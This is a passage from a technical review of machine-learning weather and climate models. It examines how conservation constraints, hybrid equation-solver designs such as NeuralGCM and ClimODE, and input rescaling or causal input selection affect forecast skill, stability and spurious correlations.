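| Temperature two metres above the ground | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Rain | 2.6% | 0.0% |

These are averages over nine training runs. The researchers also tried three sham corrections, which scrambled the geographical pattern of the real one. The real corrections did better than all three, so the gains came from their physical content and not merely from altering the output. In longer forecasts, though, the rain error was 2.5% higher with corrections over ten days and 1.8% higher over thirty. By contrast, FuXi's gains from its corrections grew with lead time. The two studies scored rain and trained their networks differently, so they do not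 directly contradict each other.

The networks had also come to depend on the corrections. In a smaller test with three training runs, Zhang and colleagues switched the corrections off during forecasting and compared networks trained with and without them. The networks trained with corrections had rain errors 60% higher at one day and 7% higher at three days, but 13% lower at ten days and 16% lower at thirty. The researchers had predicted that the gap would grow with lead time.

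The network also depended on the correction for dry air. With the corrections off at both stages, the average pressure of dry air drifted by up to 1,332 Pa within three days. A version of ACE2 that its developers trained without the constraint from the start stayed within 20 Pa for 1,000 days. Zhang and colleagues started with a network that had always been trained with the correction, and 2,400 further training updates were probably too few for it to learn to do without it.

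The same thing happened with an energy correction in a newer model from the ACE family. In two networks trained with the correction, switching it on during forecasting cut the one-day error in 500 hPa height by 4% and 32%. In two networks trained without it, switching it on changed that error by less than 0.1% and raised the thirty-day rain error by 7% and 10%. A large benefit from switching a correction on can therefore mean that the network learned to rely on it during training.

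Training the network on its own output reduced this problem, as it had for CAMulator. When Zhang and colleagues added a small loss term for the uncorrected rain, the three-day error without corrections went from 4.9% above that of networks trained without corrections to 4.4% below it. The corrected one-day forecasts also improved by 0.7%.

All of these tests used months from ACE2's original training data, so they do not show how the corrections affect forecasts of unfamiliar weather.

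### Conserving dry air without retraining

*WIND* applies a conservation law only when making a forecast, without changing the network's weights. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a weather state over many small steps. At each step, the method calculates the mass of dry air in the unfinished forecast and compares it with the mass in the starting state. It then calculates a change to the whole state that would reduce the difference, and adds it to the network's own update.

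The method is more flexible than a single factor because its changes can vary from place to place and involve several variables, and the network keeps adjusting the state after each change. It is also less strict, because it steers the forecast towards the target and allows a small tolerance around it, while a correction after the last layer closes the budget directly.

In *WIND*'s 14-day forecasts for 2021, the CRPS was almost identical with and without the constraint, so conserving dry air had no measurable effect on skill. This fits the evidence from FuXi that the gains come through training, though *WIND* constrained only dry air and FuXi's largest gain was in rain.

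### Enforcing a law that the training data break

Because ERA5 does not close its own budgets, a forecaster with a hard constraint cannot match it exactly, even in principle.

Suppose ERA5 has 0.70 mm of evaporation in six hours, a rise of 0.05 mm in atmospheric water, and 0.71 mm of rain. Conserving water would leave only 0.65 mm for rain, so 0.06 mm is unexplained. A forecast that conserves water exactly must therefore differ from ERA5 somewhere. If errors in the three quantities count equally, the total squared error is smallest when each quantity changes by 0.02 mm, giving 0.72 mm of evaporation, a rise of 0.03 mm in atmospheric water, and 0.69 mm of rain.

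Enforcing exact water conservation seems to do little harm in practice, because ERA5's water errors nearly cancel over time. The version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 has an average bias of −0.05 mm a day in rain and −0.04 mm a day in evaporation, while rain and evaporation themselves each average about 3 mm a day. These biases are slightly larger than those of the version trained on a physics-based model, whose budgets are easier to close. ACE2's developers did not try to make it conserve energy, partly because the physics-based models it learns from have sizeable errors in their own energy budgets.

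The best argument for enforcing the law is that plain FuXi's budget errors did not average out as ERA5's did, although they were about as large at any one time. FuXi's atmosphere tended to gain energy as the forecast went on. Training covered at most 72 hours and measured the error in each field, so a small imbalance of constant sign added very little to the loss. Over a longer rollout the imbalance accumulates, and a correction at every step prevents that.

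## What does building in an equation solver change?

In a hybrid model, a numerical solver calculates part of the forecast from the equations of air motion, and a trained network supplies the rest. This differs from a hard constraint, which corrects a forecast after the network has made it. The network in a hybrid model usually handles the processes that physics-based models parameterize, such as clouds and radiation.

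Developers of early hybrids trained the network without the solver and then inserted it into an existing model. The combination often became unstable or drifted away from a realistic climate. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* by training the network and the solver together. Their model, Google's NeuralGCM, is the best-studied hybrid.

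### How NeuralGCM makes a forecast

NeuralGCM calculates how fast the atmosphere is changing as a sum of two parts:

dx/dt = solver(x) + network(x, sunlight, sea surface)

The solver computes the large-scale flow, including how heat and water move around the globe and how rotation and pressure differences affect the wind. Its equations assume hydrostatic balance. The network adds the effects of everything the grid cannot resolve, such as cloud formation, rain, radiation and small-scale motion.

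The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, with the same weights for every column on Earth. Its inputs are the column's wind, temperature, pressure and water, how these change horizontally, the incoming sunlight, the sea-surface temperature and the sea ice.

A forecast starts from ERA5 data, which a small network called the encoder helps convert from pressure levels to the solver's terrain-following levels. The encoder also removes the false waves that a solver tends to produce when its starting state doesn't quite fit its equations. The solver then steps forward in short intervals. To save computing time, the model updates the network's contribution only about every 30 simulated minutes. At the end, a decoder converts the result back to pressure levels.

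This separation between solver and network makes the water budget easier to interpret. Only the solver can move water from one column to another, so the water the network adds to a column must be evaporation minus rain. The model's maps of rain minus evaporation are close to ERA5's, though it underestimates extremes in the tropics. But the budget closes by definition, whatever the network does, and this version of NeuralGCM cannot separate rain from evaporation.

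### Training through the solver

Kochkov and colleagues made the solver differentiable. During training, the model forecasts several days ahead, and the gradient of the loss passes back through hundreds of solver steps to the network's weights.

Suppose, for example, that a disturbance should shrink by 1% per step, but the solver and a separately trained network together make it grow by 1%. After one step the error is only 2% of the disturbance, so it adds little to a loss on single steps. After 200 steps the disturbance should have shrunk to 0.13 times its original size but has grown to 7.3 times that size, which adds a lot to a loss on the whole forecast.

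The training forecasts had to start at 6 hours and lengthen gradually, because early in training the model was unstable in forecasts of several days. The version that makes a single forecast was trained on forecasts of up to 3 days, and the ensemble version on forecasts of up to 5.

NeuralGCM's loss is also designed to avoid blurring. Its squared-error term filters out more small-scale waves as the forecast gets longer, so the model isn't penalized for misplacing a small feature several days ahead. A second term compares the forecast's energy spectrum with ERA5's, and a third penalizes average bias. NeuralGCM's spectrum changes less over ten days than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but this can't be attributed to the solver alone, because neither of those models was trained with a loss like this one.

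Joint training takes a lot of compute. According to Kasteleyn and colleagues, NeuralGCM needs about six times as much as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Passing gradients through so many steps is a likely reason. The finished model takes little compute to run. On a single AI chip, the version with a 140 km grid simulates 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours. In the same time, X-SHiELD, a physics-based model detailed enough to resolve large clouds, simulates 19 days on 13,824 processor cores. Most of that difference comes from NeuralGCM's much coarser grid.

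### Why a column network might depend less on location

GraphCast and most other learned forecasters process the whole globe at once and receive latitude and longitude as inputs, so they can learn a separate rule for each region. Kochkov and colleagues list neither coordinate among the inputs to NeuralGCM's column network, and they expected the model to generalize better for this reason. The project outline *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time* gives the example of a column network that could learn from winter in Spain and apply what it learned to summer in the United Kingdom.

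This could help in a warmer climate, because a column network becomes unreliable only for columns unlike any in the archive. If Britain warms by 2 °C, its air will still resemble air further south that is already in the archive.

However, the network could still infer a column's location from its weather. Strong sunlight over sea ice occurs only in the polar summer, and a surface pressure near 600 hPa occurs only on a few high plateaus. The network could therefore learn rules that work for one place.

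Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested both on each year from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors tended to grow in years further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This fits the argument, but the two models differ in much more than their access to location, and the climate changed little in five years.

### Forecast skill

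Kochkov and colleagues tested 732 forecasts from 2020. In the first one to three days, GraphCast and the version of NeuralGCM with a 0.7° grid had the lowest RMSE of the models compared, with small differences between variables. NeuralGCM's ensemble version had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for almost all variables, heights and lead times up to 15 days, although its grid was eight times coarser. NeuralGCM's single forecast of Hurricane Laura in 2020 was sharper than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather but blurrier than that of ECMWF's HRES.

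NeuralGCM's winds were also closer to the right balance than GraphCast's. GraphCast's ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind got worse as the forecast went on, while NeuralGCM's changed slightly in the first few days and then held steady. HRES was still a little closer to ERA5 than NeuralGCM was.

The differentiable solver allowed a newer version to train directly on rainfall measured by satellites. ERA5 has well-known errors in rain, so this removes one source of false patterns. *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model forecasts rain better than ECMWF's ensemble in the medium range, despite a coarse grid spacing of 2.8° (roughly 300 km). In long simulations, the model's rainfall was also more realistic than that of ERA5 and existing climate models.

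### Long runs and warmer oceans

Kochkov and colleagues used NeuralGCM to simulate 40 years with observed sea-surface temperatures, starting from 37 different dates in 1980. Only 22 of the runs stayed stable to the end. Those 22 reproduced the global warming in ERA5, and each had smaller regional biases in temperature at 850 hPa than 22 physics-based models given the same kind of ocean data. The comparison leaves out the 15 runs that became unstable, and much of the warming came from the prescribed ocean temperatures.

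A harder test raises the ocean temperature everywhere by the same amount. With 1 or 2 °C of warming, NeuralGCM showed some of the responses that climate scientists expect. With 4 °C, its response diverged from expectations, and the simulations with warmer oceans also drifted. The researchers conclude that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. One possible reason, based on the column argument, is that at 4 °C the warmest tropical oceans are much warmer than any in the archive, so the network had no warmer region to learn from.

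*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 2 and 4 °C of warming on eight learned and hybrid models, including two newer versions of NeuralGCM. All eight were trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The rules barred carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and learn when particular El Niños happened. The models' responses to warmer oceans differed widely. Nobody has observed such a world, so physics-based models provide only a plausible reference for judging these responses. The researchers had expected large errors or instability in any model whose design did not explicitly prevent them.

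Hybrid models do not always reproduce recent climate change better than purely learned ones. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* compared NeuralGCM, a hybrid, with the purely learned ACE2 and physics-based models. Both NeuralGCM and ACE2 reproduced warming high above the tropics better than the physics-based models did, but ACE2 best reproduced the vertical pattern of warming outside the tropics. None of the models captured the drying of the south-western United States. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, treats good performance on the historical record as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a climate model.

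The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote in *AI and climate modeling update* (November 2026) that physics-based models with learned components remain mostly experimental and are developing more slowly than people expected. He gave two reasons. Older climate models are written in Fortran, which is hard to connect to networks written in Python, and learned components become unstable or produce nonsense more often than standard formulas do.

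### ClimODE: weather carried by a learned flow

NeuralGCM's solver contains the full equations for large-scale flow. A lighter approach keeps a single equation and lets a network learn what goes into it. Verma, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *ClimODE*, treat each weather variable u as a quantity that a flow **v** carries around the globe:

∂u/∂t = −**v**·∇u − u∇·**v**

The first term on the right represents transport by the flow. If the temperature falls by 1 °C every 100 km towards the north and the flow comes from the north at 10 m/s, the air at a fixed point cools by 0.36 °C an hour. The second term raises u where the flow converges and lowers it where the flow spreads out. Together, the two terms redistribute the quantity without changing its total.

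Each variable has its own flow, which is not the real wind, and a network predicts how that flow accelerates. A solver steps the variables and their flows forward one hour at a time. A second network, the emission model, then adds gains and losses such as the daily cycle of heating, and estimates the uncertainty.

The total of each variable stays constant to about one part in 10¹² before the emission model acts. But no law of nature keeps total temperature constant. Air that converges near the ground mostly rises, and its temperature doesn't accumulate as the second term implies. Verma and colleagues also rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1, so the conserved total is not an amount of heat. The equation is better understood as a useful assumption about how weather patterns move than as a conservation law like those the hard constraints enforce.

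ClimODE covers five variables on a very coarse grid of 32 by 64 points. Verma and colleagues trained it on ten years of ERA5 and tested it on 2017 and 2018. They also retrained two other learned forecasters, ClimaX and FourCastNet, on the same data.

| RMSE one day ahead | ClimaX | FourCastNet | ClimODE | ECMWF's IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 365 | 333 | 193 | 51 |
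| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 2.17 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Temperature near the ground (K) | 2.37 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Eastward wind near the ground (m/s) | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.01 | 1.11 |

ClimODE beat both networks, but its geopotential error was almost four times that of the IFS. By day six, its lead over ClimaX in geopotential had nearly vanished, with an error of 784 against 802. Verma and colleagues did not compare it with Pangu-Weather or GraphCast, whose code was unavailable during the review period. Since Pangu-Weather was already beating the IFS on many scores in 2023, ClimODE was far behind the leading models. It is also hard to scale up. *FlowCast-ODE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it slows down greatly when the grid spacing shrinks from 5.6° to 1°, and so used its published scores instead of rerunning it. *PIANO* (2025) keeps ClimODE's equations but trains the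 model to forecast step by step from the true earlier states, and reports lower errors for all variables.

One experiment isolates the equation's contribution. Verma and colleagues started with a network that could learn any continuous change in the weather, then added the transport equation, the attention layers that link distant regions, and the emission model one at a time. The equation and the emission model improved forecasts the most, and attention the least. In this small model, the assumption that weather moves made forecasts clearly more accurate.

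Even with a built-in equation solver, ClimODE still depends on location. Its networks receive latitude, longitude, time of day and season, along with products of the place and time inputs, so they can learn that a certain place is usually warm on July afternoons. Verma and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the model would remain reliable as the climate changes.

### A solver without physics

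FlowCast-ODE, the model of He and colleagues, also uses an equation solver, but a network learns the whole equation from data. The only built-in assumption is that the atmosphere changes continuously.

The purpose is to counter a false pattern in ERA5. ECMWF builds the archive in 12-hour windows, and the global kinetic energy jumps between windows, at around 09:00 and 21:00 UTC. Nothing in the real atmosphere causes these jumps, but a network that trains on hourly data learns to reproduce them. He and colleagues first trained their network on six-hour intervals, which make the jumps less prominent, and then on hourly data. The resulting forecasts change much more smoothly across those two times than ERA5 does.

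Their errors still grow faster just after 09:00 and 21:00, partly because they are measured against ERA5, which jumps at those times. A forecasting model that stopped following this false pattern would score worse on the usual measure.

### Equations added to two networks in the South Pacific

The most direct evidence on what a solver adds comes from comparing the same network with and without one. *Physics-Constrained Neural Networks for Improved Short-Term Weather Forecasting* (Bugaev, Buzaev et al., 2026) does this for PredFormer and IAM4VP, two video-prediction networks designed by other researchers. It uses hourly ERA5 data for a region of the South Pacific, with 2000 to 2003 for training and 2004 for testing.

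The equations came from WeatherGFT, an earlier hybrid that alternates network layers with a solver for wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential. Bugaev and colleagues first improved this solver, which treated the effect of the Earth's rotation as the same at every latitude. That is badly wrong for a region from 5.6° N to 39.4° S, because the effect changes sign at the equator. They let the effect vary with latitude, handled sharp fronts more accurately, and added a little friction to suppress noise. These changes allowed time steps four times as long and cut the mean squared error over a day by up to 26%.

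The two networks use the solver differently. PredFormer forecasts all 12 hours at once from the previous 12, and the equation blocks then refine each hour separately. IAM4VP forecasts one hour at a time from past data and its own earlier forecasts, so the equations act at every step and affect the next forecast.

The table shows how far each model's average error was above that of the best model at the same lead time.

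| Model | 1 h | 3 h | 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 60 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredFormer | 60% | 42% | 20% | 5% | best | best |
| PredFormer with equations | 50% | 42% | 27% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| IAM4VP | best | 8% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| IAM4VP with equations | best | best | best | best | 8% | 10% |
| WeatherGFT | 20% | 17% | 13% | 10% | 12% | 18% |

IAM4VP with equations was the best model, or tied for best, up to 12 hours. At 24 and 60 hours, the plain PredFormer outperformed every hybrid.

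Adding the equations to PredFormer lowered its error by about 6% at one hour, made no difference at three, and raised it by 4–6% from six hours on. Adding them to IAM4VP lowered its error by 5–7% between 3 and 12 hours and made no difference at 24 and 60. Bugaev and colleagues summarize the improvement over the first 12 hours as 8–22%, which is larger than these average gains. Some variables did improve much more than the average. For example, the error in geopotential at 150 hPa fell by 40% at three hours and 16% at twelve.

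The researchers offer two reasons why the benefit fades. First, the simplified equations leave out processes too small for the grid, as well as radiation and heat from the surface, which matter more as time passes. Second, errors accumulate. Once the network's forecast has drifted from a plausible state, the solver starts from the wrong weather, and a correction applied afterwards cannot fix the error. This fits the finding that, of the two designs, the equations helped more in the network that used them at every step.

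The limited region probably contributes too. Over 60 hours, a jet stream of 30 m/s carries air about 6,500 km, more than half the width of the region, and no model in the study received any information about incoming weather. The solver also has trouble at the edges, where it lacks the neighbouring values it needs to compute derivatives. In a separate test, the researchers made the weight on the equations a learned parameter, and it fell near the borders of the map.

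Bugaev and colleagues also say that their hybrids preserve physical consistency better. They support this with example maps that show sharper gradients and fewer grid patterns, not with measurements of budgets or balances.

### Why hybrids can still fail the spatial tests

The best evidence for hybrid models is their physical consistency. Over ten days, NeuralGCM kept its water and energy close to ERA5's and its spectrum steady. This does not mean that the learned part follows general rules. The hybrid models that Höver and colleagues tested failed the spatial tests, as did the purely learned ones.

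The equations of motion are the same everywhere, so a correct solver cannot cause that failure. A network that takes only local inputs should not cause it either, at least when researchers rotate the whole world by 180° of longitude. Each column would keep its sunlight, sea temperature and air, so the network would give the same answer in the new position. A hybrid built only from these two parts would therefore pass this test. If a hybrid fails, some other part of it must be tied to fixed places on the map, such as a learned setting for each stretch of land.

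The latitude-reversal test is harder to pass because a column network would have to learn to treat the two mirror images alike, and neither the solver nor the usual loss requires that.

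## Can physics-informed methods remove a spurious correlation?

Physics penalties and hard constraints mostly act on the fields a forecasting model produces. A spurious correlation lies in how those fields depend on the inputs, and a constraint on the output can leave that dependence unchanged. Other methods change the dependence by removing suspect inputs, rescaling them or fixing in advance how one of them enters the model. Several of these have worked, but mostly in networks that represent convection inside climate models, in regional models and in climate emulators. Only two have been tested on global forecasts: a way of encoding position on a fine grid, and a 2021 design that forecast a single variable.

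### An output constraint in the two-input case

In the two-input case, the forecaster gave the by-product X2 four times the weight of the physical signal X1. Suppose it must also forecast a second quantity Z, such as the water flowing into a reservoir, and that a physical law makes Z exactly twice the rain:

Z = 2Y

The forecast of Z has its own weights, v₁ and v₂. It satisfies the law for every input if v₁ = 2w₁ and v₂ = 2w₂. These equations allow any values of w₁ and w₂. The best separate fit for Z has weights of 1/3 and 4/3, which already satisfy the law, so imposing it changes nothing. After the link between X2 and the rain breaks, the error in Y is 1.28, as before, and the error in Z is four times as large, but the two forecasts still satisfy the law exactly. Hydrostatic balance links temperature to thickness in much the same way.

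A penalty that ties the forecast to the physical input works differently. Adding (forecast − X1)² to the loss, with the same weight as the ordinary error, changes the two equations for the weights to

2w₁ + w₂ = 3/2
w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ = 7/12 and w₂ = 1/3, so X1 now has the larger weight.

| Training rule | Weights on X1 and X2 | Error while the link holds | Error after it breaks |
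|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Ordinary loss, with Z = 2Y required | 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Penalty for departing from X1 | 7/12 and 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Penalty for departing from X2 | 1/12 and 5/6 | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| X2 removed | 1/2 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty halves the error after the break but increases the error during training. The forecaster still relies on X2. Even with the best possible weight on the penalty, its error after the break is 0.64, compared with 0.50 for a forecaster that never receives X2. The same penalty does harm if the developer picks the wrong input, as the fourth row shows. The benefit comes from knowing which input is physical, and the conservation laws and balances do not provide that knowledge.

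### Networks that conserve energy and still fail

An experiment with convection shows the same gap in a real network. Some researchers train networks to replace the formulas that climate models use to calculate how convection heats and moistens each column of air. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on SPCAM simulations of a planet without land. SPCAM is a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud model inside each of its grid cells.

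The researchers built three kinds of network. The first had no constraints, the second had a penalty for breaking conservation laws, and the third conserved mass, energy and radiation to within rounding error. In the training climate, the third was about as accurate as the first. They then warmed the sea surface by 4 °C everywhere and tested the networks on the tropics of this warmer world. All three failed, with errors as large as a fivefold overestimate of how much convection moistens the air.

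Counting the equations helps to explain why exact conservation made so little difference. The networks turned 304 inputs into 218 outputs under four conservation equations. A linear network of that size would have 218 × 304 = 66,272 weights. Four equations that hold for every input would fix 4 × 304 = 1,216 of them, or less than 2%, and the training data would determine the rest.

This failure may not have come from a spurious correlation. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so the warmest columns lay outside the range of the training data, and even a network that relied only on physical relationships could go wrong there. But the experiment shows that a network can obey its conservation laws exactly and still respond wrongly to its inputs.

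### A convection scheme that mistook an effect for a cause

The clearest case of researchers finding and removing a spurious correlation also comes from convection. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network on 80 days of a simulation of an ocean-covered planet. The simulation's 4 km grid was fine enough to resolve storm systems, and they averaged its output to grid cells 160 km wide. The network predicted the heating and moistening of a column of air from its temperature and water content at every height, the sea-surface temperature, and sunlight. When they connected the network to a solver for the large-scale flow, the combined simulation blew up within days.

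To find the cause, Brenowitz and Bretherton computed the network's sensitivities. The heating and moistening it predicted at every height depended strongly on humidity near 200 hPa, around 12 km up. An extra gram of water per kilogram of air at that height made the network dry all the air below by more than 10 grams per kilogram a day. They compared this with sensitivities that another researcher had measured by disturbing a cloud-resolving model. In that model, the heating at each height depended mainly on the air below, because convection starts near the ground and grows upwards.

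The false dependence arose because storms carry water up to 200 hPa, where it lasts only about three hours, the same as the interval between the simulation's saved states. High humidity at that height therefore almost always meant that a storm was raining below. The network treated this effect of rain as a cause. This was harmless in the training data, but in a simulation it created a feedback loop. A little extra moisture at 200 hPa made the network predict more rain and heating, the heating strengthened the rising air, and the rising air brought up more moisture.

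Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained a network without humidity above about 450 hPa or temperature above about 225 hPa. It ran for up to 100 days without blowing up, and its moistening was about a tenth as sensitive to the inputs. Over ten days, its errors in temperature and humidity were about half those of the same coarse model with no convection scheme, but that is a weak benchmark because the model without a scheme blew up after nine days. The repaired version also drifted, with rain minus evaporation in the tropics becoming about 40% too weak and the Hadley circulation losing half its strength.

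The cause of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers changed the network's outputs as well as its inputs. They made it predict no heating or moistening above those heights, apart from a later statistical correction. A second study separated the two inputs and changed nothing else. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, combined the network's sensitivities with simple equations for gravity waves, the ripples that form when air rises or sinks and buoyancy pushes it back. They used this to calculate which waves would grow and how fast they would travel. Waves that both grew and travelled faster than about 5 m/s predicted a blow-up.

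| Upper-level inputs the network keeps | Fastest growing wave | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Blew up |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | – |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | – |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing only humidity, the input with the obvious fault, did not remove the fast waves. Temperature at those heights also responds to the storms below, so it can probably carry the same false signal. After a developer deletes one suspect input, the model may therefore still learn the correlation from another.

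Brenowitz and colleagues also had a network trained on SPCAM. It crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days, and the same remedy, removing the upper-level inputs, did not help. They suspected that the network fitted its data imperfectly and needed more tuning. SPCAM records the state of each column before its cloud model acts on it, so its data separate causes from effects much more cleanly than three-hourly snapshots do. A crash alone is therefore weak evidence of a spurious correlation. The evidence in the 2019 case combined a false sensitivity, an explanation for it and a repair that worked.

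### Choosing inputs with a causal test

Brenowitz and Bretherton called their repair a crude human intervention and hoped for an automatic one. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023) tried an automatic method on SPCAM that selects inputs by testing for cause and effect.

Their networks had 94 possible inputs and 65 outputs. For each output, in each of the planet's 8,192 columns, the method started with all 94 inputs and removed any that had no correlation with the output. It then removed any whose correlation disappeared after accounting for the strongest other input, then for the two strongest, and so on. The method kept an input only if it passed these tests in a large enough share of the columns. The researchers then trained a separate network for each output, using only the inputs kept for that output,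 and compared these networks with ones that received all 94.

The test assumes that the data include every common cause of the inputs and outputs. The two-input case violates this assumption, because C causes both the rain and the by-product, X2, but is not among the forecaster's inputs. The correlation between X2 and the rain is still 0.82 after accounting for X1, while the correlation between X1 and the rain is 0.41 after accounting for X2. The test would therefore keep both inputs and rank X2 higher. If the forecaster received C, X2 would add nothing and the test would remove it.

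SPCAM nearly meets this condition because the inputs include most of what its cloud model receives, omitting only a few variables such as cloud water and ozone. Weather observations are much further from meeting it.

The networks with selected inputs ran stably inside the climate model and produced a climate close to SPCAM's own. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues also report that the ordinary networks relied on spurious links and gave too little importance to the physical drivers. Their conference abstract, *The key role of causal discovery to improve data-driven parameterizations* (2023), states that the selected-input version clearly outperformed the ordinary one in climate simulations. However, the full paper found that the two versions performed about equally well in climates absent from the training data. Even with selected inputs, a warmer climate can still push the remaining physical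 inputs outside their training range.

### Inputs that stay the same in a warmer climate

Another approach is to change the inputs so that data from a warmer climate resemble the training data. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) replaced three inputs to networks that represent convection and related processes.

- They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, the amount as a share of the most the air can hold. That maximum rises by about 7% per degree, so it grows by roughly 70% over 8 °C of warming, while relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1.
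- They replaced temperature with the buoyancy that air rising from near the surface would have at each height.
- They rescaled the heat that evaporation carries from the surface by the dryness of the air just above it, which leaves a quantity that depends mainly on the wind.

The researchers trained the networks on a cold version of SPCAM's ocean planet and tested them on a version 8 °C warmer and on a cold planet with continents. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted heating and moistening, in W²/m⁴.

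| Trained on the cold ocean planet | Same climate | 8 °C warmer | With continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs and extra regularization | 198 | 483 | 224 |

Rescaling the inputs cut the error in the warmer climate by about 80% with no loss of accuracy in the original one. A network trained directly on the warmer climate had an error of 362, so rescaling removed most of the extra error caused by never having seen that climate. The ordinary network did worse than simple linear regression in both unfamiliar settings, and its error in the warmer climate rose as training in the cold one continued. The extra regularization, two standard techniques against overfitting, helped most when the researchers added continents.

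Rescaling the inputs did not always help. When the researchers trained on the planet with continents and tested on the ocean planet at the same temperature, the error was 312 with rescaled inputs and 247 with ordinary ones.

There is also some evidence that rescaling the inputs changed what the networks relied on. Beucler and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. With ordinary inputs, the predicted heating at one height depended on humidity and temperature throughout the lower atmosphere, and humidity higher up appeared to influence predicted moistening lower down. They suspect that some of these links were not causal. With rescaled inputs, predictions at each height depended mostly on conditions near that height.

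Choosing such replacements by hand takes expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, let a network find them. One part compresses each column's temperature and water into a few new variables, and a second part predicts the effects of convection from those variables. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

- the error in rebuilding the original column from the new variables
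- the error in the predicted effects of convection, using the present climate only
- the distance between the distributions of the new variables in the present climate and in one 4 °C warmer

CERA therefore needs weather states from the warmer climate, which a climate model can supply, but not the correct outputs for them. Liu and O'Gorman measured the share of variance that each network explained, averaged over five training runs. From the present climate to the warmer one, the share fell from 0.72 to 0.26 for a network with ordinary inputs, from 0.72 to 0.46 for one with relative humidity and buoyancy chosen by hand as inputs, and from 0.75 to 0.53 with CERA. The hand-chosen inputs gave the most consistent results across training runs.

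Matching distributions protects against inputs that move out of range, which is a different problem from the one in the two-input case. There, X2's distribution stays the same when the link breaks. CERA compares the distribution of each new variable separately, so it would not discard X2 on that basis. These methods protect against a broken link only if the new inputs also capture the physical relationship, as relative humidity does for saturation.

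All the figures for rescaled inputs come from networks running on their own. Connecting a network to a solver is a harder test, because the network's errors change the weather it receives next. In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024), Lin, Bhouri and colleagues trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs on SPCAM's ocean planet. They then ran each network inside the climate model for a year with the sea surface 4 °C warmer.

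| Inputs | Simulations that lasted the year |
|---|---|
| Amount of water vapour | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus north–south wind, ozone and the Sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus the previous step's heating and moistening | 14% |

Using relative humidity as an input nearly tripled the survival rate, but most simulations still failed. Tests without the solver would also have given a misleading ranking. In the warmer climate, the networks that added wind, ozone and the Sun's angle made larger errors in those tests than the networks with relative humidity alone, yet more of their simulations lasted the year. The researchers see the larger errors as a possible sign of overfitting. Lin and colleagues conclude that networks with better inputs still need to be trained on simulations of several climates.

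### Position, grids and unseen regions

A forecasting model can also learn rules that depend on the layout of its grid. The global emulator in *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* is designed to address this. Its grid is made from the faces of a cube, so the distance and direction of one step along a row vary with location, but a standard position encoding counts only rows and columns. The new encoding projects each tile of the grid, about 576 km wide, onto a flat plane touching the globe at the tile's centre, and describes each position by its distance east and north of that centre. The model also converts all the winds in a tile to the same east and north directions.

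The network trains on separate tiles and blends overlapping tiles into a global forecast only when it makes a prediction. This works because little information can cross a tile in one ten-minute step, in which even sound travels only about 200 km. In the test with the rotated cube, forecasts lost much less accuracy with this encoding than with the standard one.

Among methods that act on how a network uses its inputs, this one has been tested most directly on global weather, but the test was narrow. The emulator learned from 17 days of output from a physics-based model, its forecasts ran for at most 24 hours, and large-scale biases grew over that time. Rotating the grid also leaves the weather in the same place on Earth, so a network could pass the test and still have learned a separate rule for the Sahara.

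Chattopadhyay, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) earlier tried something similar in *Towards physically consistent data-driven weather forecasting*, using a very simple global model that forecast only the height of the 500 hPa surface, on a grid of 32 by 64 points. They added a step that uses six learned numbers to shift, rotate and stretch the network's internal map of the weather, so that it could better follow weather patterns as they turn and change size. In tests on 2018, this step improved forecast skill by 45%. However, it does not guarantee that rotating the input weather rotates the forecast in the same way, and higher accuracy in an ordinary year does not show that the network treats all places alike.

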